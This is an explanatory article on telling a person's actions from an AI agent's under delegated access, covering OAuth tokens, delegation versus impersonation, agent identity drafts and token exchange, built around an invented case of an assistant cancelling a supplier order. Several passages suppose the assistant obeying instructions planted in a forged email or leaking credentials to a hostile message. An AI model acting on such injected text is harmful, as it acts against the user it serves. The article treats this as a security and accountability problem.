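# Telling a person's actions from an AI agent's when the agent holds long-lived delegated access

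## How software comes to act under a person's name

Delegated access means that a person lets software use an online account for them. Calendar apps, budgeting tools and email add-ons have worked this way for years. An AI agent (software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a user) typically gets its access the same way. The person approves a request once, and the software can then read, write or send without asking again. Many services record what the software does under the person's name alone, so someone reading the record later cannot tell whether the person or the agent acted.

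AI agents "often act indistinguishably from users", according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity. When an agent makes an API call (a request from one program to another) for a user, the service often logs it exactly as if the user had acted directly.

In a survey reported in Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 31% of organizations let an agent run under a human user's identity. Some 52% use an application or workload identity (an account for software rather than for a person), 43% use a shared service account, and 36% give the agent a dedicated identity. The answers overlap because one organization can do several of these. Asked how clearly they could tell agent actions from human ones, 68% did not choose "very clearly". Yet 69% agreed that they could trace an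 agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. Both results can hold if tracing means investigating after the fact. The Cloud Security Alliance disclosed in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that the survey drew 228 responses in January 2026, and that Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The survey is decent evidence that the confusion is widespread, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

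### A cancelled order

In an invented example, an employee named Maya connects an AI assistant to her account on 12 January 2026 and lets it read and send her mail and manage her calendar. On 9 September, 240 days later, the assistant emails a supplier to cancel an order, and the only name in the mail log is "Maya".

Maya may have asked for the cancellation that morning, or the assistant may have acted on an instruction she gave in the spring or on a line in somebody else's email. The log entry would look the same in each case, and also if Maya had typed the message herself. Following the permission from the moment she gave it helps show why.

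### From shared passwords to tokens

People who wanted software to use their accounts once had to give it their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The software had to store the password, typically in readable form. It could reach far more than it needed, and the person couldn't limit which data it could access or for how long. Cutting off one application meant changing the password, which cut off all the others, and a break-in at any one of them exposed the account. Password sharing also makes attribution very difficult, because a service that receives the correct password has no reason to suspect that anyone but the owner has logged in.

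OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, gives the software a credential of its own instead. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, have drafted a successor that removes features now known to be insecure. It was still a draft in September 2026, and it keeps the same four parties:

- The user, whom the specifications call the "resource owner", can grant access to the account. This is Maya.
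- The client is the registered software that asks for access, here the assistant.
- The authorization server checks who the user is, records her permission and issues credentials to the client.
- The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and checks the client's credential first. Maya's mail and calendar services play this part.

One company can run both servers, and the user may never notice that there are two.

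### One authorization, step by step

On 12 January the exchange between these parties runs roughly as follows.

1. The assistant sends Maya's browser to the authorization server with a request that identifies the assistant and lists the scopes it wants. A scope is a named range of permission. OAuth itself defines none, so providers write their own. Google, for instance, has a Gmail scope called gmail.readonly, with the description "View your email messages and settings", and another called gmail.send, with the description "Send email on your behalf". Microsoft has a scope called Calendars.ReadWrite for software that needs to change a calendar as well as read it.
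2. The authorization server asks Maya to sign in and shows her a consent screen with the requested permissions. Her password goes to this server only, and the assistant never sees it.
3. Maya approves. The server records her permission, and this recorded permission is the grant. It then returns her browser to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary credential whose only use is to obtain a token.
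4. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server, and authenticates itself if it has credentials for doing so. The server checks the code and replies with an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token.
5. The assistant calls the mail service's API and presents the access token with the request. The mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request, and then carries the request out.
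6. Access tokens are short-lived, which limits the harm if one leaks. When the token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Maya does not have to do anything.

(The specifications use "authorization grant" for the credential that the client trades for a token, such as the code. In ordinary use the grant is the permission behind it.)

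Refreshing is what turns one afternoon's approval into access that lasts for months. If each access token lasted an hour and the assistant worked around the clock, the September email would travel on something like the 5,760th token since Maya clicked "approve". The refresh token itself never goes to the mail service, and OAuth does not require an access token to carry the date on which the user agreed. So the mail service may well have in front of it a token that is a few minutes old, with no sign that the decision behind it dates from January. (How long a refresh token keeps working is up to the authorization server.)

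The division of labour between the two servers adds to this. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server can evaluate its policies when it creates an access token, so the resource server then only needs to validate the token. This saves the resource server a lot of work on every call, and it also means that the mail service does not have to check whether Maya would want this particular message sent.

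The scopes do not help much here, because they describe technical operations. "Send email on your behalf" covers both a birthday greeting and the cancellation of an order. Google ranks its scopes by sensitivity, but the ranking is based on how much user data a scope exposes. It therefore puts gmail.send one class below gmail.readonly, which is in the most tightly controlled class, even though sending is the permission with consequences in Maya's case.

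### Who is this, and may it do this?

These steps involve two easily confused kinds of check. Authentication verifies an identity, and authorization determines what a party with that identity may do. South divides agent authentication into two tasks. A service has to confirm the agent software's identity, and somebody has to authenticate the user and record which permissions she intends to delegate to that software.

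In January, Maya's authorization server could authenticate both Maya, when she signed in, and the assistant, when it exchanged its authorization code. In September, the server can still authenticate the assistant each time it asks for a fresh token, but Maya is absent, so the server relies on what she approved 240 days earlier.

The OAuth 2.1 draft by Hardt and colleagues states that OAuth is an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol. A valid access token shows that a request falls within a permission, but not who made the request or whether a person made it at all. A bearer token, the common kind, does not even show which program is presenting it, since anyone who holds the token can use it. The draft recommends binding tokens to a particular sender so that a thief cannot simply replay them. A log that puts "Maya" next to the September email therefore identifies her as the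 sender, when the token showed only that her permission covered the message.

### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), which specifies how software can trade one token for another, provides the standard definitions of impersonation and delegation. When A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within a defined context, and the token's recipient cannot tell A from B. The impersonation may be visible to other parts of the system, but it doesn't have to be. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and the recipient can tell that A is representing B and using some of B's rights. A delegation token typically contains information about both the subject, whose authority it carries, and the actor, who makes the request. The authorization server determines whether to issue such a token.

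An authorization server can deliberately permit impersonation in this sense, so the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. The server can also limit it to certain rights, a short time or a single use. The problem is that the recipient cannot tell that software is acting instead of the person.

Because the definition depends on the recipient, the same action can count as delegation at one point in a system and impersonation at another. Maya's authorization server identifies the assistant as a separate client. The mail service may also do so if the access token includes the client's identifier. But the person who reads the mail log doesn't know the assistant was involved, and neither does the supplier, who sees only an email from Maya. South recommends replacing impersonation with explicit delegation throughout, so that the agent proves what it may do for the user and everyone downstream can still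 identify it as a separate party.

Microsoft uses "delegated access" for software that acts on behalf of a signed-in user, and "app-only access" for software that acts under its own identity with no user present. With delegated access, the software needs its own permission and can reach only what the user can. If an application has permission to read all files and acts for a user called Tom, it can open only the files that Tom can open. This limit is useful, but it does not determine whose name appears in a log, and product documentation can mislead readers about that.

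Keeping the client's identifier in the log would help a little, but South calls a bare client ID uninformative. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a discussion draft for the group that maintains OAuth, add that no standard OAuth field marks a request as coming from an automated agent, so services have to guess from signals such as unusual traffic. In their example, Charlie lets a research agent use his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers, which looks like an attack or scraping, so the database locks the account. This shuts out Charlie as well as the agent before anyone has looked at a log.

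### What a sound attribution must answer

To attribute the September email properly, an investigator needs answers to four questions:

- Whose authority did the action use?
- Which software acted?
- Who or what prompted the action?
- Which grant covered it, and when did the user give that grant?

Maya's mail log shows only that the message was sent with the rights of her account. The software that sent it could have been her ordinary mail program, the assistant, or any other application she has allowed to send mail.

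The cause of the action is probably the hardest to recover. South points out that users control conventional software through button clicks, forms and menus, which leave a clear and auditable sign of what they intended. An agent has to interpret free text, forwarded email threads, images or voice recordings. The cancellation might have resulted from a sentence Maya typed that morning, or from text in an incoming message that the model mistook for an instruction from her. Even perfect credentials would not distinguish these possibilities. Telling them apart requires a record of what the agent received and what it did as a result.

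The grant is easier to find, but it is easy to read too much into it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the authority a user gives in advance from evidence that the user approved a specific action. In their example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a Saturday picnic, and by Tuesday afternoon it has chosen a site and wants to book it. Permission to book park sites shows that the assistant may make bookings in principle, but not that Alice agreed to this site, on this date, for $25. OAuth has no standard way to produce or verify proof of that agreement. The draft sets out gaps but proposes no mechanism to fill them. Maya's grant of 12 January likewise establishes that the assistant could send mail for her, but it contains nothing about suppliers or orders.

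Establishing what happened doesn't settle who should bear the blame. Suppose the investigator finds that the assistant sent the email using Maya's authority, that a forged message from a stranger prompted it, and that the January grant covered it. Maya's employer could still argue that she should have disconnected an assistant she had stopped watching. Maya could reply that the company let her install it, and both could blame the vendor for selling a product that acts on instructions from strangers. Those disputes depend on contracts, workplace rules and law. Blame can also be assigned without the facts. If company policy makes employees answerable for every message sent from their accounts, Maya is answerable for the cancellation even if no one learns what sent it. The company would still have good reason to find out, since an assistant that sent one such email can send another.

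## Giving the agent an identity of its own

An investigator who asks which software sent Maya's September email could get several correct answers. The vendor's assistant sent it, but so did one copy of that assistant, running in one session and using one version of a language model. Before anyone can give the agent its own name, they have to decide which of these the name should refer to.

### What the name refers to

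To distinguish the options, suppose also that the vendor runs the assistant for 40,000 customers under a single OAuth registration, and that Maya had two sessions running on 9 September. She was using one to plan a trip, and the other was sorting her incoming mail. The mail-sorting session had started a sub-agent (a helper that an agent launches for part of a task) to deal with suppliers.

| The name refers to | What the investigator learns | What stays unknown |
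|---|---|---|
| The vendor's product | This vendor's assistant sent the email, so Maya's ordinary mail program did not | Which copy acted, and under which permission |
| The registered client | Which entry to look up at the authorization server, and so which grant applied | Which of the copies under that registration acted |
| One running instance | Which copy to examine or shut down | Which of that copy's jobs led to the email |
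| One session | Whether to read the trip-planning instructions or the incoming mail | Which step in the session went wrong |
| A sub-agent | The supplier helper sent the email, on instructions from another program | Why the other program gave those instructions |
| The model version | Whether a known fault in that model might explain the email | Which of the many copies using that model acted |

"Instance" is the vaguest of these terms. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, counts a session, a single task or a runtime as an instance, so the word can cover something that lasts ten minutes or ten months. If Maya's assistant has run as one instance since January, the instance's name doesn't distinguish the trip planning from the mail sorting. If every session is a new instance, the name distinguishes them well, but someone has to keep a record linking the instance that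 acted in September to the one Maya connected in January.

OAuth identifies only the registered client. McGuinness describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent platform registers one client ID and runs many agents under it at once, and the services they call receive only that ID. In Maya's case the token also identifies her, which narrows 40,000 customers down to one but doesn't distinguish her two sessions. Nor would the client ID reveal that a copy working for another customer had obtained her token, because that copy would present the same ID. To stop one of her sessions, the mail service would have to either block the client ID, which would cut off every customer, or revoke Maya's grant, which would stop both sessions.

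Sub-agents make it even harder to tell who made a request. According to the minutes of a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, Karthik Rampalli said that sub-agents act with the credentials of the agent that launched them, so to an outside service every request seems to come from that agent. Another participant replied that OAuth already has ways to stop programs from sharing credentials.

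McGuinness would keep the shared client ID and add a second identifier for the instance. An "agent attester", typically the platform's own control software, creates the identifier and signs evidence about the instance. The authorization server checks this evidence and puts the instance's name into the access token, using the "act" claim when the agent is working for a user. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the general method, which also works for software other than agents. Both proposals are first versions by a single author. Their distinction between an instance's identifier and that of its class has some wider support, since participants in a June 2026 meeting of the OAuth group also made it, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

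### How software proves its name

A name in a log is weak evidence of who acted if any program can use that name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires every agent to hold a credential that ties its identifier to a cryptographic key.

The usual technique is to give the agent a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key and signs its requests with it. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Another party signs a statement that the public key belongs to the named agent. A service receiving a request checks the agent's signature against the agent's public key, and the statement against the other party's public key. An API key, by contrast, is a fixed string that works for anyone who copies it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity.

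They also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, because a hostile message could cause the model to disclose or misuse them. The program around the model holds the key and signs requests, so the identity belongs to that program. This protects the key, but the program will still sign a request that the model makes because of a forged email.

In January 2025, South and colleagues published an early design specifically for AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, with an agent-ID token that describes the agent and a delegation token that records what the user has authorized it to do. Separating the two matters because an agent's identity and permissions can change at different times.

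Much of the later work consists of Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless a newer version replaces it. A working group that adopts a draft has accepted it as a starting point but has not approved it as a standard.

### Treating the agent as a workload

A workload is a running piece of software, such as a program that processes payments in a company's data centre. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) group develops ways for workloads to identify themselves to one another. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, argue that an agent is a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools. If so, it can use existing identity systems. For Maya's assistant, this would work roughly as follows.

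1. The organization that runs the assistant gives it exactly one WIMSE identifier. This is a string, in the style of a web address, that is unique within a trust domain (a set of systems that rely on the same authority for identities). In the widely used SPIFFE format it might read spiffe://vendor.example/assistant/4821.
2. A provisioning system checks evidence about the assistant before giving it a credential. The evidence might include measurements of the program's code, information from the cloud platform it runs on, or proof from the hardware. Riskier deployments may require several kinds.
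3. If the evidence passes, the system issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key. It can check again each time it renews the credential.
4. The assistant authenticates to Maya's authorization server with this credential instead of a permanent secret. The resulting access token gives the assistant's identity as the client and Maya's as the subject.

An organization that follows the rule of one identifier per agent still has to decide whether two running copies of the assistant are one agent or two. If the vendor gave all 40,000 customers' copies the same identifier, the investigator would be no better off than with the shared client ID. An organization that wants to attribute individual actions needs more specific identifiers.

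Kasselman and colleagues published revision 03, the last under their own names, on 6 July 2026. The WIMSE group has since adopted the work, and by 9 September its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced theirs. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, their term for the full set of functions from identifiers to monitoring.

The group had reservations. Yaron Sheffer supported taking up the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). He asked whether the WIMSE mechanisms and OAuth could each stand alone, and how they would work together. The July IETF minutes record one participant opposing adoption because the draft conflated definitions, and another doubting that all agents are workloads and asking whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count. Many personal assistants may be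 closer to that description than to the payment program. If Maya had installed hers on her own laptop, no company platform would check its code or issue its credentials.

### Letting a platform vouch for thousands of agents

If 40,000 assistants each have their own identity, an administrator at each outside service might have to register every one. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each service instead be set up once to trust the platform that hosts the assistants. Its five authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity.

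An administrator configures the service's authorization server to accept the identity provider that the platform runs. The platform gives each agent an opaque identifier and never reassigns it. When an agent needs access, the platform's identity provider signs a document naming that agent, and the agent trades this document for an access token. The authorization server does not reject an agent just because it is new. It applies its own access policy, which can take account of what the platform asserts about the agent. (The "grant" in the title is the signed document, not a permission that a user has given.)

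This method covers agents acting on their own behalf, so Maya's assistant could use it to search a supplier's catalogue under its own name, but not to open her mailbox. Carleton and colleagues leave access on behalf of users out of scope and intend the method to work alongside delegation methods in which the agent appears as the actor. At the July WIMSE meeting, Paul Carleton of Anthropic presented the related problem of reaching a user's data when the user is unavailable. The IETF minutes show participants suggesting that this problem belonged with the OAuth group instead.

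Revision 02 of the Workload Authorization Grant appeared on 2 November 2026. No working group has adopted it. The draft calls itself "early, exploratory" and says that it represents neither a committed design nor the plans of its authors' employers. Carleton (2026) wrote the first version alone in August to apply the AIMS framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer.

### A signing key for every agent

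*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives each agent instance an identity that any service can check. In OAuth, whose 2012 standard Hardt edited, a client ID is recognized only by the server that issued it, so one from Google is meaningless at GitHub. Hardt argues that workload identity solves this inside a single enterprise but doesn't help an agent that works across organizations or a tool that runs outside any enterprise platform.

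1. Maya's assistant generates a key pair and proves its identity to an agent provider, a server that manages agents' identities. The assistant's vendor might well run this server.
2. The provider issues an agent token, which ties the assistant's public key to a name such as aauth:assistant-4821@vendor.example. Hardt recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours, so that the provider has to decide at least daily whether to keep vouching for the assistant.
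3. The assistant signs every request. A service that has never encountered it can find the provider's public keys at a standard web address, and use them to check the agent token and then the signature.

No one has to register the assistant with the service beforehand, but the service still has to decide which domains to trust. It can confirm that vendor.example vouches for the assistant without knowing anything about vendor.example. A fraudster could set up a domain, use it to vouch for a malicious agent and pass all of these checks.

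Hardt's draft is also inconsistent about whether an agent may vouch for itself. The main text allows a self-hosted agent to act as its own provider, using a key that its user controls, but the appendix on design choices requires a separate provider. This matters for attribution because a name that an agent gives itself shows that the same key holder has returned, but no one else has checked what that key holder is.

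Under AAuth, the service often doesn't receive the agent's name. Hardt defines five modes of access, and the service receives the name in only two of them, when it decides access based on the agent's identity alone and when it runs its own login or consent process for the user. In the other three, Maya's assistant would first go to her person server, a server that she chooses to represent her. The person server issues a token that identifies Maya to that one service, and the assistant uses it in place of the agent token. This token doesn't include the assistant's name, and neither does the further token that the service may require to authorize the request.

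Hardt wants Maya's history with a service to survive if she switches to another vendor's assistant. A service that cannot identify the product calling it also cannot favour one product or block another. The tokens still contain the assistant's public key, so a thief without the private key cannot use them. But the investigator of the September email would probably need records from both the mail service and the person server. The mail service could supply the email and, if it had kept it, the key used for the request. The person server could identify the assistant that held that key.

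The current version, revision 11, dates from 25 September 2026. Hardt intends AAuth to become a standard, but it remains an individual draft.

### A product already in use

Microsoft Entra is a service that organizations use to manage accounts and access. Microsoft says that Entra's Agent ID feature, which gives AI agents their own identities, is now generally available.

An organization begins by creating a blueprint, a template from which it makes individual agent identities. Whoever creates the blueprint sets an owner and a sponsor, which Microsoft says establishes accountability. This gives an investigator someone to call. But if an IT manager sponsored the assistant that Maya uses, the sponsor field would not show whether Maya, the manager or anyone else had asked for the cancellation.

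Each agent identity has its own object ID and serves as the agent's main account. Some systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft lets an organization also give the agent a user account. Entra marks this second account as belonging to an AI agent and links it to exactly one agent identity.

Microsoft places the credentials on the blueprint rather than on each agent made from it, and the agents use them to request access tokens. The agents also inherit permissions that an organization gives to the blueprint. This makes it easier to run many similar agents, but it also makes their separate names weaker evidence than they look, because a thief with the blueprint's credentials could presumably obtain tokens in the name of any of its agents.

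Another gap is that the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches mail, files and other Microsoft data, do not yet mark agents as a separate type. According to Microsoft, requests from an agent identity appear as application requests, while requests from an agent's user account appear as user requests. To identify the agents' requests, an investigator has to match the activity log with the Entra sign-in log. Someone with only the activity log could mistake an agent's user account for an employee's. The log would still show a different account from Maya's, which is an improvement on the log she started with.

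### Who vouches, and what happens when something changes

| Approach | Who vouches for the agent | What has to be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | The identity system of the organization that runs the agent | Trust in that system, and an OAuth registration or a client description published on the web |
| Carleton and colleagues | The platform that hosts the agent | One decision to trust the platform's identity provider |
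| Hardt | An agent provider | No registration, but the service needs a policy on which providers to believe |
| Microsoft | The organization's own Entra service | A blueprint and an agent identity in Entra |

Whoever vouches for the agent may have an interest in the outcome of a dispute. If the vendor issues the assistant's identity, and Maya and the vendor disagree about whether the assistant sent the September email, the vendor is both a witness and a party to the dispute. McGuinness allows a separate organization to act as the attester, which would help. But someone would have to pay for it, and the attester would need enough access to the vendor's systems to tell the assistant's instances apart.

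The proposals largely agree that an agent's identifier should stay the same when its key changes. Replacing keys often limits the damage from a stolen key, but if the identifier were derived from the key, the agent would look like a new one after each replacement. An assistant that changed its key daily would have had about 240 identifiers between Maya's approval and the cancelled order. Hardt keeps the identifier and has the provider tie the new key to it in a new agent token. McGuinness forbids deriving the identifier from a key, or giving an old identifier to a different instance if an audit might still depend on it.

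A change of model is harder to handle. If the vendor had switched the assistant to a new model in June, the assistant might have behaved quite differently by September under the same name. Kasselman and colleagues treat the model as separate from the agent that calls it, so replacing the model need not affect the agent's identifier. They allow the provisioning system to inspect configuration when it renews a credential, but don't require any particular check. Hardt lets agent providers add information to an agent token but defines no field for the model.

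McGuinness does define one. It is optional, and it records the main model that the platform has configured for an instance. If the platform changes that model, the attester must issue fresh evidence before the instance can obtain more tokens under the profile. This would tell the investigator that the June change had happened. It would not prove which model wrote the email, because McGuinness allows an instance to send individual operations to other models without updating the record. (Whether Maya's January approval should still count after such a change is a question about consent, and a better identifier doesn't answer it.)

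### When the agent's name gives away the person

An identifier that lets a service recognize Maya's assistant can also let it recognize Maya. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) warns that identifiers, or the other information exchanged to establish trust in an agent, could let different services connect one person's activities. Web tracking already does this, but Flanagan thinks agents may expose more. A browsing history might show that someone looked at several airlines, while an agent's instructions might show that they need a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and arrives in time for a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

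Identifying the specific agent instance helps an investigator attribute actions, but it also makes the person easier to track. The product's name reveals little about Maya, since 40,000 customers share it. The name of an instance that works only for her is effectively a pseudonym. If her supplier, her airline and her clinic all record that name, they can combine their logs, and if one of them knows who she is, the others can find out. Hardt accepts this point about AAuth's own agent identifiers. Each agent belongs to exactly one person and presents the same identifier everywhere, which makes it a "globally correlatable pseudonym for the person".

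Hardt's main protection against services linking Maya's activities is the person token, which gives her a different identifier at every service. Hardt acknowledges that this does not fully work. The assistant signs with the same key everywhere, and that key appears in every token, so services that compare keys can still link her activities. A separate key for each service would presumably prevent this, but AAuth doesn't use one. When the person server handles authorization, it also sees each request for access, including which service the agent wants to use. Maya can choose her person server and move to another, which gives her more control than she has over a data broker. But that one server would still hold much of the information that AAuth tries to keep services from assembling.

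Kasselman and colleagues recommend limiting what each service can read from a token. An authorization server can issue an opaque token, which contains no readable details, and the service queries the authorization server for the information it needs. They also recommend using short-lived tokens restricted to particular recipients, and logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. These precautions are sensible, but they do little to prevent tracking if the authorization server gives every service the same identifier for Maya's assistant.

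It may be better to ask what information the service needs. Flanagan points out that an agent can sometimes show that it is authorized to take an action without revealing who authorized it. The supplier that received the cancellation, for example, needed to know that the sender could cancel orders for Maya's company, and a credential could confirm this without naming Maya or her assistant. Her mail service, however, has to identify whose mailbox the assistant is using.

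A cancellation that leaves out Maya's name can still be traced if the credential's issuer keeps a private record linking the credential to her and to the assistant. The supplier could report the credential, and an investigator could ask the issuer who was behind it. Without such a record, the supplier could verify that the cancellation was authorized but not find out who sent it. But the record also lets the issuer identify Maya whenever it chooses or a court orders it to, so the privacy she gains from leaving her name out depends on how long the issuer keeps the record and who else can access it.

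## Getting a token that names both the user and the agent

The assistant's own identity can appear in Maya's mail log only if the token sent with each request names both of them, because the mail service identifies callers only by that token. The standard way to get such a token is OAuth Token Exchange, which Jones and colleagues specified in 2020. A client sends the authorization server one or two tokens it already holds, and the server replies with a new one.

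The examples below use JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). A JWT is signed text made up of named fields called claims. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check that nobody has altered it.

### The request, field by field

Suppose the assistant wants to email the supplier on 9 September. It sends Maya's authorization server a request with these fields:

| Field | What the assistant sends | Required? |
|---|---|---|
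| grant_type | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange | Yes |
| subject_token | A token that represents Maya | Yes |
| subject_token_type | The type of that token | Yes |
| actor_token | A token that represents the assistant | No |
| actor_token_type | The type of that token | Only with an actor_token |
| audience or resource | The service where it will use the new token, by name or by address | No |
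| scope | The permission it wants, here mail.send | No |
| requested_token_type | The type of token it wants back | No |

The actor token, which identifies the assistant, is optional. Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible with only a subject token, so a builder who leaves out the actor token should expect impersonation. Including it doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether the new token will identify both parties.

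Maya is absent in September, and the specification doesn't cover how the client gets a subject token that represents her. It does define a type identifier for refresh tokens, so a server could accept the refresh token that descends from her January grant as the subject token. The new token would then name both Maya and the agent correctly, but it would still be based on a decision she made 240 days earlier.

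It is also better to keep each request narrow, because the requested scopes apply at every service in the request. For example, a request for read and write access that names the mail and calendar services asks for both kinds of access at both services.

### What the server checks

The server must validate the subject token and, if there is one, the actor token. The checks depend on the token's type, and Jones and colleagues leave the details to each implementation. They also let the operator decide whether the client must authenticate, but warn that without authentication anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others.

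*Token Exchange for AI Agents*, WSO2's documentation for its identity server, describes a further check, in which the server verifies that the agent named in the actor token is a registered and active identity in the organization. An administrator could therefore stop the assistant from getting new tokens this way by deactivating it.

Two valid tokens do not establish that this assistant may act for Maya. A stranger's agent could hold a perfectly good actor token too. The server can settle the matter from its own policy, or it can look in the subject token for an optional claim called may_act, which identifies a party eligible to act for the subject. In Maya's subject token it might read:

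```json
"may_act": { "sub": "assistant-4821@vendor.example" }
```

The server compares this name with the "sub" claim of the actor token. In an example from Ping Identity, the user's token has a may_act claim naming an API gateway, and the gateway's actor token has the same name as its subject. A may_act claim shows only that a party may become the actor. It doesn't show that Maya chose the assistant, because the issuer writes the claim and the specification doesn't require the issuer to ask her.

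If either token is invalid or unacceptable under the server's policy, the server returns an invalid_request error. If it will not issue a token for the requested service, it should return invalid_target.

### Two tokens for the same email

If the server accepts the request and decides on delegation, the new token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "mail.example",
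  "exp": 1788948000,
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant-4821@vendor.example"
  }
}
```

The impersonation version lacks the last claim:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "mail.example",
  "exp": 1788948000,
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "sub": "maya@company.example"
}
```

In both, "iss" is the authorization server that issued the token, "aud" is the service the token is for, and "exp" is when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 10:00 UTC on 9 September 2026). The "sub" claim identifies Maya as the subject, and "act" identifies the assistant as the actor.

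Suppose the assistant uses one of these tokens to send the cancellation at 09:14. The mail service can then log the following about the four things an investigator needs to know:

| | From the delegation token | From the impersonation token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority the action used | Maya's | Maya's |
| Which software acted | assistant-4821 | Unknown |
| What prompted the action | Unknown | Unknown |
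| Which grant covered it, and when Maya gave it | The scope mail.send, but no grant or date | The scope mail.send, but no grant or date |

An issuer can add a client_id claim to either token. In the impersonation token, the claim would at least let the mail service log the vendor's registered client, but 40,000 customers share that client.

The "act" claim helps only if the mail service reads it. A service written before anyone thought about agents will probably take the user's name from "sub", ignore the rest, and log Maya alone. A service that does read it can use it for more than logging. Jones and colleagues allow the current actor to count in access decisions, so the mail service could let Maya delete her whole mailbox but refuse the same request from her assistant. (One "act" claim can also contain another, which allows a token to record a chain of agents.)

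The new token is only loosely tied to the tokens exchanged for it. Renewing the subject token doesn't extend the new one, and revoking the subject token doesn't necessarily cancel it. If Maya had disconnected the assistant at 09:10, a token issued at 09:00 might still have worked at 09:14, unless the operator had built a way to pass the revocation on. The server typically doesn't issue a refresh token with an exchange, but Jones and colleagues permit one when the client has to keep working after the original credential expires, for example because the user is not present. An operator who allows this has another long-lived credential to track.

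### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft's identity platform does something similar by a different route. Suppose Maya types her requests into a chat app, which forwards them to a server where the assistant runs, and the assistant needs her mail. According to Microsoft, the flow would work like this:

1. The chat app calls the assistant's server with an access token intended for that server.
2. The assistant's server sends this token to Microsoft in a field called assertion. It authenticates with its own secret or certificate, and sets a field called requested_token_use to on_behalf_of.
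3. Microsoft checks the server's credentials and the token. The token's audience must be the application making the request, so the server cannot redeem a token meant for some other application.
4. Microsoft issues a new token for the mail service, and the assistant's server uses it.

The request has no actor_token field. Microsoft can identify the application making the request because the application has just authenticated. The request also uses an older OAuth grant type, jwt-bearer, instead of the one for token exchange.

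The calling application appears in the new token's appid claim if the token is version 1.0, or its azp claim if it is version 2.0. Neither Microsoft's list of access token claims nor the sample token in the flow's documentation includes an "act" claim. The decoded sample contains an appid, the application's display name (TodoDotnetObo), the User.Read permission and several claims about the user.

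For Maya's email, the application in that claim would be the assistant's server. The chat app where she typed would not appear in the token, so an investigator who needed it would have to look for the earlier call. The token identifies Maya with two claims, "sub" and "oid". Her "sub" value is different for each application, while her "oid" stays the same across applications within her organization, so someone who matched records by "sub" could mistake her for several people.

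A mail service that reads appid can tell the assistant's server from Maya, so this counts as delegation under Jones and colleagues' definition, even without an "act" claim. Microsoft's activity logs also have a field for the client application's ID. But Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, a guide for agent developers, describes the same flow as letting an agent act "as if the user is performing them". Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably expect impersonation.

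An ordinary appid doesn't show whether the application is an AI agent. The tokens Microsoft issues to agents with their own Entra identities include extra claims that do. When such an agent acts for a person, Microsoft puts the agent's application ID in appid or azp, the person's ID in oid, and the value 11, meaning "agent identity", in the xms_act_fct claim. That claim is the kind of marker that Chen and colleagues found missing from standard OAuth, but other companies' services may not recognize it.

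According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, users can't interactively consent to an individual agent identity. Instead, an administrator approves the permissions on the agent's blueprint. The resulting token can correctly identify both Maya and the agent even if Maya has never seen a screen naming that agent.

### Other things called "on behalf of"

A vendor's statement that its agent acts "on behalf of" users doesn't establish what will appear in the log. Besides the Microsoft flow above, the phrase can mean any of the following:

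- Auth0, an identity service owned by Okta, uses the name for its version of token exchange. Auth0's *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange* takes only the user's token as input, but the result does have an "act" claim, because Auth0 fills it in from the client's own authentication. Auth0 also tells customers to skip the user consent screen for these clients, which it treats as part of the customer's own system.
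- The IETF's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026) gives a client access "on behalf of a user" in another organization's systems. The user doesn't directly approve the access at the authorization server.
- Microsoft uses the same on_behalf_of setting when an agent acts through a user account of its own. The user in that token is the agent's account, so Maya has no part in it.
- Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, has long had a permission called Send on Behalf, which lets one person send mail for another's mailbox. The recipient sees both names. A related permission, Send As, shows the recipient only the mailbox owner's name. Email thus had its own versions of delegation and impersonation long before AI agents.

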